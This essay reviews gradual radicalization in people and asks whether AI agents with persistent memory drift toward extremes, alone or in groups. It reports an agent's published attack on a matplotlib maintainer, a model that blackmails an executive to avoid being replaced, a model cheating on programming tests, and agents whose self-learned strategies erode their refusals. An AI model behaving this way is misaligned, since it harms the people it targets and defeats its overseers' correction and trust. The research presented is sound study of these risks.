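Gradual escalation could also affect bystanders. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported that people accept others' misconduct more readily when it worsens gradually than when it changes abruptly. Relying on this result would be unwise at present, because a Harvard investigation concluded that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies this. Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in her joint work, examines this paper.

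### How militants got there

McCauley and Moskalenko's main historical case is Adrian Michailov, a Russian student of the 1870s. He joined young radicals who went to live among the peasants and spread socialist ideas. In 1878 one of his comrades fatally stabbed General Mezentsev, the head of the tsar's political police, and Michailov drove the carriage in which the killer and another comrade escaped. This was far more extreme than teaching peasants, but his own part was only to drive. A group can keep each member's step small by dividing up the work, even when the group as a whole commits murder.

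The sociologist Donatella della Porta collected life histories of left-wing militants in Italy and Germany. Many of the Italians had first served in the squads that protected demonstrations, where they got used to fighting the police and fascists. One told her that he had never coolly chosen to become a terrorist. He said it happened step by step, through his relationship with a friend called Guido and the people he worked with. Of the 1,214 Italian militants in della Porta's data, about 70 per cent had at least one friend in the organization before they joined.

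Former militants' accounts are good evidence that many of them took small steps, but weaker evidence that the steps changed them. A clandestine group has reason to start recruits on minor tasks, such as carrying messages, even if they are ready to shoot on the first day, because any of them might be an informer. Former militants also have reason to remember a gradual drift, because it makes them seem less to blame than a decision would.

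The order in which belief, ties and action change varies widely. Germaine Lindsay adopted his beliefs before he formed his ties, whereas some of Sageman's militants formed ties first. Ziad Munson's interviews with American anti-abortion activists, published in 2008, provide a clearer example of action coming before belief. Nearly half of the activists had been undecided or in favour of abortion rights when they first took part. They had often come because a friend brought them along. Taking part can evidently help to create a conviction. However, these were mostly lawful activists, and Munson's interviews would have missed newcomers who never came round to the cause.

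Information about how quickly people radicalize is rougher, because the starting date is often a guess. A START brief on Americans who fought abroad, or tried to, gives the average time from first contact with extremist beliefs to extremist action as 18 months in 2005 and 13 months in 2016, which is long enough for many small steps.

### Fast converts and people who stop

Some people, such as the Palestinian bomber Wafa Idriss and the German militant Volker Speitel, seem to reach extreme acts without a series of barely noticeable steps. Both had already been involved in their conflicts, Idriss as a medical volunteer and Speitel by supporting prisoners. A defender of the slippery slope could count this as earlier steps, but the last step was still enormous in both cases.

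Other conversions look sudden only because nobody noticed the earlier steps. After Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in July 2016, the French interior minister said he seemed to have become radicalized very quickly. A week later, the Paris prosecutor said he had apparently planned the attack for months. However, unseen steps shouldn't be used to explain away every sudden case, the way unnoticed floors could be used to defend the staircase model against any counterexample.

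People who stop partway are a bigger problem for the small-steps explanation because there are so many of them. Most people who put up posters for a radical cause never store a bag for it. Perhaps nobody asked them, or they had family and friends outside the movement who would have been horrified, or the next act was recognizably different from the last. Each reason is plausible, but each also means that the small steps themselves explain less of why some people go further.

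If every act strengthens commitment, a smaller share of recruits should leave at each later step. But selection alone could produce the same pattern, as it can in condensation, so a falling dropout rate would not confirm the theory. Suppose a group has 40 recruits who would do anything for it and 40 waverers, and half the waverers still in the group leave at each step. Then 20 of 80 recruits (25 per cent) leave at the first step, 10 of 60 (17 per cent) at the second and 5 of 50 (10 per cent) at the third, although nobody's commitment has changed.

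## Could a single AI agent with memory radicalize itself?

A recruit who has just hidden a bag for a militant group compares the next request with that act rather than with her starting point. An AI agent could change in a similar way. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and takes several actions towards a task. Many agents keep notes on what they have done and read them before they act again. If an agent exaggerates a little in its notes and then follows them, it starts each round from a slightly more extreme position. Researchers call this kind of gradual, unintended change "drift".

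Drift is broader than radicalization. An agent that grows careless about passwords has drifted, but it has been radicalized only if it comes to support one side of a conflict more strongly. An agent's "beliefs" here are the answers it gives, and its "stance" is how strongly those answers favour one side. Neither word implies that it has convictions as people do.

### What an agent carries from one session to the next

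A language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers its developers adjust during training, and its context, the text it processes to produce that output. The weights usually stay the same while people use the model, so a model that starts a new session with an empty context has kept nothing from the last one. An agent with persistent memory stores notes or records, which software adds to its context in later sessions.

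*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a program for running such agents, keeps this material in a folder of text files. SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, AGENTS.md contains its working rules, and a separate file holds its memories. When a session outgrows the model's context, the program replaces the older part with a summary. An agent can also rewrite its own SOUL.md if its operator, the person who runs it, allows this.

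Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides everything that can carry a change forward into five layers.

| Layer | What can change it | How well people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The developer's first, general training | Only by testing behaviour |
| Later training | The developer's training in how to behave and what to refuse | Only by testing behaviour |
| Self-description | An edit to a file such as SOUL.md | Well: people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one |
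| Memory | Notes the agent stores | Partly: people can read the notes but not see how strongly they will affect later actions |
| New weights | Further training on the agent's own output | Hardly at all, except by testing behaviour |

An operator who watches only the self-description could therefore miss a change that has already reached the notes.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent fixes bugs in other people's software. It submits a fix, and one of the project's maintainers rejects it because the project is short of reviewers. The agent stores the summary "maintainer rejected my fix without reviewing it". A week later, it prepares another fix for the same project. The agent's software retrieves the summary, and the agent opens its message by complaining about the lack of review. The maintainer replies curtly. The agent's new summary is "this project is hostile to AI contributors",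 and it will read that before its third attempt.

Each note is fairly close to the one before, but the last no longer mentions the shortage of reviewers. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call the distortion of facts through repeated summarizing "semantic drift". They point out that a bad document in a fixed collection spoils one answer, whereas a bad note in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting can spoil later notes too. They propose a design for safer memory but do not measure how often these problems occur.

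A simple model, made up for illustration, shows when the loop would run away:

stance next = (1 − m) × b + m × g × (stance now)

Here b is the stance that training gave the agent, m is the weight of memory in its next action, and g is the factor by which each summary exaggerates the agent's stance. Suppose 0 is neutral, b is 0.2, m is 0.6, and each summary exaggerates by a fifth, so g is 1.2. After one round, the stance is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.224.

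| Weight of memory (m) | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.29 | Settles at about 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.90 | Settles at 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 20.9 | Grows without limit |

The stance settles at (1 − m)b ÷ (1 − mg) if m × g is less than 1. Otherwise it never settles, and with these summaries that happens once memory has a weight of about 0.83. After one round the three agents are almost indistinguishable, so a single-session test would not reveal which of them will keep growing more extreme instead of settling.

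Memory alone does not change the agent's stance in this model. If the summaries are accurate (g = 1), the stance stays at 0.2 however much weight memory has. If they tone the stance down by a tenth and memory has a weight of 0.9, it settles at about 0.11, which is milder than the trained stance. The stance runs away only if the summaries keep exaggerating in the same direction and nothing outside the loop corrects them. Even then, a real stance cannot grow past the most extreme position available.

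The model lets researchers study the general worry by measuring how strongly stored text affects what an agent does, whether summaries exaggerate, and whether the changes accumulate.

### Changing a model's answers by debate and reading

Text in the context can change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question before and after a task that added text to their context. One task was a debate in which two models from different companies took opposite sides on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 risky requests from users. In a one-sided version, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In a reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and answered 51 political survey questions. In a research task, they looked for material themselves and took notes.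 The table shows how often, in per cent, four of the models changed their stated beliefs.

| | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The 54.7 per cent for GPT-5 comes from an argument with an opponent, and the 27.2 per cent for Grok 4 comes from reading texts with the opposite political slant, so neither model was alone with its own notes. The research task comes closest to that situation, and it changed stated beliefs least.

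The models also shifted toward the opposing side, whereas self-radicalization would require them to become more extreme in their original views. Geng and colleagues repeated the intentional tasks with a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. After the debates, GPT-5 had moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side. A model that started at 80 and moved that far would finish at about 51, which is almost neutral. In the experiments on group polarization, by contrast, like-minded people moved further in the direction they already leaned.

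The models' behaviour changed as well as their stated beliefs. When Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which the choice of a tool implied an opinion, GPT-5's behaviour shifted in 9.9 per cent of cases after it did its own research, while its stated beliefs shifted in only 1.7 per cent. An operator who checked on an agent by asking for its views could therefore miss a change in its behaviour. In the persuasion task, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

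### Memories that have nothing to do with the task

Stored notes can affect an agent's actions even when the notes are irrelevant to the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents five or six memories about a user's private habits and then a professional task. In one example, the user liked to skim novels, and the researchers tested whether this memory would lead the agent to choose a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one when merging a large product catalogue.

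The researchers built 105 such scenarios in seven fields, including health care, finance and law. For each, they measured the share of important settings that the agent changed for the worse, compared with its choices when it had no memories. Across the eight models they tested, this share was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories, and between 0.38 and 0.83 with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The problem persisted in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are both newer than the models in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

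These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Dabas and colleagues designed the test as a worst case. A program rewrote each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, as when a memory and a setting both contained the word "quick". When the researchers gave each scenario memories written for a different scenario and removed the shared words, 85 per cent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 per cent in GPT-5.4.

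The most relevant result for the loop comes from Dabas and colleagues, who had a simulated user mention the same habits in conversation and let three common memory programs decide what to store. The programs often dropped the personal setting and kept the preference as a general rule. For example, "likes to skim novels" might become "prefers quick options". This is a real example of a summary that goes further than the original, as g does in the model. But the agent never wrote new notes about its own quick choices and read those back, so the experiment covers only one pass through the loop and can't show whether the exaggeration grows.

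### What remains after an edit is undone

Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original character file is an effective remedy when the file has changed for the worse. The original file told an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. An edited version told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. During a training phase with the edited file, simulated users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent could store notes about this. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the notes. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's responses to five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

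| Condition | Strength of the decisive style | Bias towards acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original file, no notes | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Edited file, no notes | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Edited file, with notes | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Original file restored, notes kept | 5.4 | 5.2 |

The edit to the file raised the decisive style by 5 points. After Tallam undid the edit, 3.4 points remained (a ratio of 0.68), so the notes preserved about two-thirds of the change.

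Tallam calls the experiment "a narrow proof-of-concept, not a full benchmark". It used one family of models, a few tasks and a model as the judge. It also lacks a necessary control, in which the agent collects notes from the same impatient users under the original file. Those users would probably have taught it to be decisive anyway, so part of the 3.4 points may be unrelated to the edit. Memory preserved the change in this experiment but showed no sign of amplifying it. Adding notes to the edited file left the decisive style at exactly 7.0.

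### Agents that learn from their own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, came closest to testing the whole loop. They had a coding agent based on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software problems and draw strategies from its attempts. Then they put those strategies into its context and asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of such requests before the three rounds and 54.4 per cent afterwards. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

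Nobody had tried to corrupt this agent. Its notes were about how to solve programming problems, and presumably focused more on completing tasks than on whether to do them. But filling the context with any programming advice might also make a model treat the next request as routine. Testing the agent with textbook advice of the same length would show how much its own experience contributed.

Shao and colleagues found something similar in customer service, medicine, sales and finance. They wrote 40 sets of past actions and ratings by hand and tested how seven models used them. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the user or the business. GPT-5 consistently did this least. One medical agent, whose record showed success with reassurance, told a user who had been shot to try deep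 breathing. The researchers report similar results when agents gathered the experience themselves in simulated conversations.

Shao and colleagues also studied agents whose weights change. Some systems invent their own exercises and then train on their solutions. The team trained two small models this way for 200 steps and measured every 10 steps how safely the models responded to harmful requests. Their responses became gradually less safe over the whole run. Another agent, which had learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

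### Which way does the drift go?

Only some of these papers measure drift in the sense of change that accumulates over time.

| Work | Source of the change | Repeated measurement? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Debate, persuasion and reading | Yes, for some tasks | Away from the original view, in debate and persuasion |
| Dabas and colleagues | Fixed notes about a user | No | Towards the trait in the notes |
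| Tallam | An edited self-description and notes | No, compares four conditions | Towards the edit, with no further growth |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Strategies from the agent's own work | Before and after three rounds | Fewer refusals |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Training on its own solutions | Yes, every 10 steps | Less safe |
| Lam and colleagues | Repeated summarizing | No, conceptual | None measured |

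Models move towards whatever is in their context, whether that is an opponent's argument, a user's impatience or a list of tricks that worked, so they don't all move in the same direction. If the text favoured one side of a conflict, they would probably move towards that side, but nothing in these results suggests that agents left to themselves move towards political extremes.

The most consistent change is that Shao and colleagues' agents lost their caution. This is dangerous, but it differs from radicalization because an agent that has stopped refusing harmful requests will help either side of a conflict, while a person who has come to believe in a violent cause will refuse to help its enemies.

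Some changes may be improvements. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, in which new evidence changes a belief, from drift, in which a belief changes without new evidence. The paper applies this distinction to chatbot users, and its benchmark tests whether models keep track of users' changing opinions, but the distinction applies to agents as well. If GPT-5 changed its answer to a moral dilemma because its opponent had the better argument, it did what a reasonable person would do. Geng and colleagues' percentages don't separate such cases from compliance. Myakala and colleagues also mention work by Dongre and others on conditions in which drift levels off in a long conversation, as the illustrative model would predict whenever m × g is below 1.

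There is little evidence on newer models in the case that matters most here, agents that learn from their own work. Dabas and colleagues found that memories still strongly affected models of early 2026, but the experiments on such agents used models from 2025 or earlier. Developers may since have trained their models to ignore irrelevant notes, but they have also given agents longer tasks and more memory, which would tend to increase memory's influence.

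### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

None of these experiments gave an agent anything like a grievance, but in February 2026 an agent outside the laboratory behaved as though it had one. An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make part of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, slightly faster. The change addressed a problem labelled "Good first issue", according to the programmer Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, closed the proposal because the project had set that issue aside for human contributors.

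The agent searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. It then commented on the closed request with a link to the post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder." *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) is the agent's own account of the episode. In it, the agent complains that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speed-up from Shambaugh but not its own 36 per cent speed-up, and it attributes his decision to ego and insecurity. Under the heading "Counterattack", it lists what it did to him. The lessons it lists include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", and it plans to record further incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

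In the agent's account, a personal grievance becomes a political one. The agent describes Shambaugh's rejection of some code as discrimination, and by the end it presents AI contributors in general as the victims. The account is also a real example of the summarizing step in the loop, because Shambaugh's actual reason, that the issue was for human contributors, appears only as evidence of prejudice. But the episode took about two hours by the agent's own count, so it can't show that the agent had been getting more hostile over days or weeks.

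The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule, blog often about its work and "reflect on improvements". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional".

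The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. The published statement says that the operator "did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that the word "not" is missing.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It opens by calling the agent "a scientific programming God!" and later says "Don’t stand down" and "Don’t let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It tells the agent to have strong opinions and to support free speech. It also says "Don't be an asshole", so the agent broke at least one instruction when it attacked Shambaugh. The last lines invite the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

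Shambaugh considers it plausible that the agent used this invitation to make itself more combative. Parts of the file look like text that a model wrote, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared or changed. But "Your a scientific programming God!" contains a mistake that people make far more often than language models do, and the file instructs the agent to tell its user about any changes. Wilson and colleagues cite Shambaugh as having documented a case of personality drift, and they denied their own agents permission to edit SOUL.md for that reason. Their description goes further than Shambaugh's own account, since he thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several of the lines and the agent edited or added others. A dated history of the file would settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

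Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His main evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing 8 hours in. That makes it likely that software was running the account, but an operator could still have messaged it at any point, and the only independent records are those on GitHub, the website that hosts the code.

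The agent's later behavior is evidence against a runaway loop. If "Fight back" had become a rule that grew stronger each time the agent read it, we would expect more attacks, since the agent went on submitting code to other projects. Instead it published an apology within the same 59 hours and, by Shambaugh's account, attacked nobody else. The operator's remark about professionalism may have stopped it, or the agent may never have saved its lessons anywhere it would read them again.

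### Imitation, a frustrated goal or something like anger?

A person who did what the agent did would probably have been angry. An agent's doing it has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different things.

MJ Rathbun may have been imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many angry posts about software maintainers. A model playing a character who never stands down is therefore likely to write a furious blog post when a maintainer rejects its code. If this is right, the attack depended on the character, and a different SOUL.md should have produced a different response. Wilson and colleagues' experiment supports this. For a week, they ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions per agent. An agent with an argumentative SOUL.md used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared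 with 11 for an agent with the default file and the same underlying model. MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between models from several companies, so the agent's consistent behaviour from one session to the next probably came from its files rather than the changing weights.

It may instead have been pursuing a goal. The operator had told the agent to get fixes into scientific software, Shambaugh stood in the way, and public pressure can change a maintainer's mind. This explanation requires neither anger nor a combative character, and it fits the agent's plan to appeal to the other maintainers. But insulting a volunteer was unlikely to get a small speed-up accepted, and the agent could have moved on to thousands of other projects. If the goal explained everything, the agent would probably also have attacked maintainers who rejected its code for technical reasons, and there is no report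 that it did.

Or the rejection may have produced an internal state that works like an emotion. Researchers have studied this explanation the most directly, by looking inside a model.

### Emotion-like states in a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, while it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged these lists and subtracted the average for all emotions, which left a pattern typical of stories about that emotion.

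The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user says they have taken Tylenol, a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grows stronger as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even though only the number in the message changes. The patterns also affect what the model does. When researchers added the "blissful" pattern to the model's activity as it read a description of a task, a technique called steering, the model became more likely to choose that task. Steering with "hostile" made it less likely to.

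Anthropic's summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes two experiments on harmful behaviour. In one, the model plays an assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of these tests. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering towards "anger" also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

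In the other experiment, the model faced programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating on the tests. Steering the model with this pattern made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. An agent's tone is therefore a poor guide to its internal state. An agent may also write angrily without any internal state like anger, so MJ Rathbun's furious prose doesn't show that such a state was driving it.

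These experiments show that the third explanation of the attack is possible in principle. A repeated setback can set off an internal state in a model, and that state can make harmful behaviour more likely. But the experiments don't show that this happened to MJ Rathbun. Nobody recorded the agent's internal activity, and its operator has not said which models it was using. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the experiments also don't show that a model feels anything. They think the internal patterns come mainly from learning to predict human writing, so this explanation overlaps with imitation. However, imitation could affect only the wording of a post, whereas these patterns also change what a model does.

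These states probably don't last the way a human grievance does. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that corresponds to the model's mood. The patterns mostly reflect the sentence the model is processing or about to write. If it writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" pattern becomes active and fades when the story is over.

Earlier text can still affect how a model processes later text. In one test, a user wrote that their marriage had been going either really well or really badly, and then described an anniversary party in exactly the same words. The model's activity while it read about the party differed between the two versions. A stored note could work in the same way. An agent that reads "this maintainer is prejudiced" at the start of every session might process each of his messages in a state resembling hostility, even though the grievance was stored only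 in the file between sessions. This is speculation, since Sofroniew and colleagues did not test stored memories, but researchers could test it with a simple experiment. They could have a maintainer reject code from a group of agents, keep the notes for half of the agents and delete them for the rest, and then count hostile responses over the following sessions.

It is harder to find a counterpart to the need to matter, which significance-quest theory puts at the root of human extremism. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between activities from a list of 64, two at a time, and turned its choices into chess-style ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the model would choose the first over the second more than 99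 times out of 100.

A model's preference for being trusted doesn't show that it needs to matter, though the two sound a little alike. Developers train models to be helpful, and a helpful assistant would choose to be trusted whether or not it had that need. To test an agent for a need like the human one, researchers would have to give it trivial work or ignore its output for many sessions, then see whether it took greater risks to get an important task.

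## Do AI agents make one another more extreme?

An AI agent's context can contain other agents' messages as well as its own notes. If several agents lean the same way, each might push the others further that way, as like-minded people do in experiments on group polarization. To test this, researchers need each agent's answer before a discussion and its private answer afterwards. They also need a control group of agents that answer twice without talking, because a model may change its answer when asked again.

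Papers on AI agents often use "polarization" to mean something else, usually variance, a measure of how widely opinions are spread. The table shows the opinions of three invented groups of four agents on a scale from -3 to +3.

| What happens | Before | After | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Stays at 2 | Falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| Group polarization | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | Rises from 2 to 2.5 | Falls from 0.5 to 0 |
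| Camp polarization | -2, -1, 1, 2 | -3, -2, 2, 3 | Stays at 0 | Rises from 2.5 to 6.5 |

In this example, group polarization reduces the variance to 0, as convergence does. A study that reported only variance would describe the second group as less polarized, although its members had become more extreme on average.

### Discussion without polarization

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. They had agents act out four situations from social science, one of them based on the group polarization experiments. They ran each simulation first without special instructions, then with one sentence added to every agent's profile describing a behaviour that might produce the effect.

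In the group polarization simulation, some of the added sentences made the agents discuss more without making the group's opinions more extreme. But in each of the four situations, at least one added sentence changed the outcome in the direction the researchers had predicted, so the right instruction can make a simulated group more or less extreme. This doesn't show whether agents without such an instruction would polarize through discussion alone.

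The other simulations show how easily such results can mislead. In a simulation of contributions to a common fund, different wordings of the same instruction moved the outcome in opposite directions. In another, which tested whether cooperation spreads, contributions sometimes changed in the first round, before the agents had seen what their partners did. Those first-round changes came from the instruction given to each agent, not from the agents influencing one another.

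*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used a design closer to the human experiments. Agents discussed a moral statement and tried to agree on a rating from 1 to 7. Each then gave its own rating, on the understanding that the others would not see it. The paper concludes that groups are more utilitarian than single models, meaning they more readily accept harm to some people for a greater benefit to others. This counts as group polarization only if the models already leaned utilitarian when they answered alone. If they initially opposed such harm and discussion weakened their opposition, the group became more moderate.

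A group can also acquire a preference that none of its members had. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds on experiments in which groups of agents had to settle on a shared linguistic convention. The groups developed a bias even when the individual agents had none. A developer who tested each agent separately would miss this bias, but preferring one word over another isn't an extreme view.

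### What can copies tell one another?

People in a like-minded group polarize largely because they hear new arguments. Five copies of one model with the same context will mostly produce the same arguments, because they also have the same training. Their messages will not be identical, since models generate text partly at random, but the copies will probably give one another far fewer new arguments than five people would.

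*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tracked when debating agents changed their answers to questions that had a correct answer. No agent changed its answer after the first turn in 90 per cent of groups based on the model Qwen, 70 per cent of Llama groups and 88 per cent of Gemma groups. Agents that reconsidered the questions alone were less likely to stop changing their answers so early. Between turns 6 and 11, the debaters produced about eight million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), but their results moved by only half a point. If political discussions between agents follow the same pattern, most of any shift in their views should come at the start.

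Agreement among copies is also weak evidence that they are right. Suppose there are five agents, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.8. Under a standard formula, the five together provide only as much evidence as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent agents. An agent that treats the other four as independent sources will become far too confident.

Copies stop being alike once they have different memories. An agent that has read about one side of a dispute for a month can offer arguments that its copies have not seen. The lack of variety among copies therefore protects new agents more than long-running ones.

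### Following the majority

Even when agents have no new arguments, they may copy one another's answers. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave the wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time when everyone else in the room had given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapted the experiment for language models. Each model saw seven earlier participants choose the same wrong answer, then had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The paper concludes that conformity depends on who the others are, and that models trust their own kind. If so, agents that know they are talking to other agents may conform more than tests with anonymous participants suggest.

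Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked models the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and confirmed that frontier models conform. Repeating the question shows how much the consensus changes a model's answers. For example, a model might answer correctly in 95 of 100 runs alone, but in only 60 after reading that everyone else disagreed. A researcher who asked only once in each condition would probably see two correct answers and conclude that the consensus had no effect.

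AI models may even conform more than people do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared human and AI groups on a task in which members choose cards and revise their choices during discussion. The AI agents followed their peers more closely than the humans did when revising, although both still somewhat favored their first choices. The statistical model fit the human data less well, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In the AI groups, a single decision to follow a majority whose choice was worse could turn the group's gain from discussion into a loss.

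As in human groups, conformity makes the average more extreme only if the majority is already more extreme than the rest. If four agents are at 0 and a fifth is at +3, conformity makes the group milder.

*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), by contrast, reports that a tiny minority of extremists moved all the other agents. In a simulated financial crisis with 104 agents, the researchers measured panic selling, rumour-sharing, belief in economic doom and the intention to withdraw money from banks. With one extremist, these rose by an average of 2.796 points over the baseline without extremists. With ten, they rose by 2.825.

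Oddly, ten extremists had hardly more effect than one. A single extremist may be enough to start a panic, after which the agents alarm one another. But the baseline may also have differed from the other runs in some way besides the number of extremists. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures and warns against treating them as a general threshold. Fear of a bank collapse also differs from support for one side of a conflict, since an agent can panic without opposing anyone.

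### Camps in simulated networks

Most research on opinion among AI agents studies whole networks, which contain several views from the start. *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier results that seem to conflict. Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing view. Piao and colleagues (2025) observed polarization in networks that thousands of agents had formed themselves.

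One reason for the difference may be who decides which agents meet. Jiang and colleagues gave agents opinions based on 5,199 Reddit comments about gun control and abortion. After every round, the software connected each agent to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its original one. Echo chambers formed in every population, including one containing only simple numerical agents that cannot read or argue, so the connection rule was enough to produce them.

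The numerical agents adopt a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions and their own original opinion. With equal weights, an agent that started at 0.8 and has neighbours averaging 0.2 moves to 0.5. No agent following this rule can become more extreme than the most extreme agent at the start. Language-model agents have no such limit, yet their populations ended up less polarized than the numerical ones. Jiang and colleagues found that this was largely because the language-model agents gave up their original positions.

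*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) suggests why. In debates over several rounds, agents converged because they accepted and rejected one another's views at unequal rates, and the study ruled out sycophancy as the cause. An agent that gives way too easily is unlikely to become a fanatic in a group with mixed views, but it would offer little resistance if most of the others were fanatics.

### What memory adds

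Memory can make agents hold on to their positions. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt an earlier simulation of echo chambers and changed one part at a time. In one version, agents summarized recent events and merged the summaries into a long-term memory, while in another they had a simpler record of what they had observed. The researchers also varied whether the software reminded each agent of its last stated belief. The table gives the final variance of beliefs, which started at 2.132.

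| Model and type of memory | With reminder | Without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, merged summaries | 2.990 | 2.695 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simpler memory | 2.641 | 2.391 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, merged summaries | 2.605 | 2.485 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, simpler memory | 2.437 | 2.298 |

For GPT-4o-mini, using both merged summaries and reminders more than tripled the increase in variance, from 0.259 with neither to 0.858 with both. Without the reminder, individual beliefs changed more than twice as much from step to step. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that merging summaries turns separate encounters into a coherent story about the agent itself, which makes its later answers more consistent and more extreme. This resembles the exaggerating summaries in the single-agent model. However, variance doesn't measure whether any like-minded group moved further in its original direction.

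With merged summaries and reminders, the GPT-4o-mini agents' beliefs came to resemble their neighbours' (a correlation of 0.41), as in an echo chamber. The Qwen3.5-4B agents' opinions spread out without sorting into like-minded neighbourhoods (a correlation of -0.11). Each result is an average of only five runs. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and Qwen3.5-4B a very small one, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

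Which opinions the agents saw mattered at least as much as how they remembered them. In the version closest to the original simulation, the variance reached 2.722 when agents saw similar opinions and 2.431 when they saw random ones. When they saw mostly opposing opinions, it fell to 1.796, below its starting value. The Republicans in the Twitter experiment, by contrast, became slightly more conservative after seeing posts from the other side for a month.

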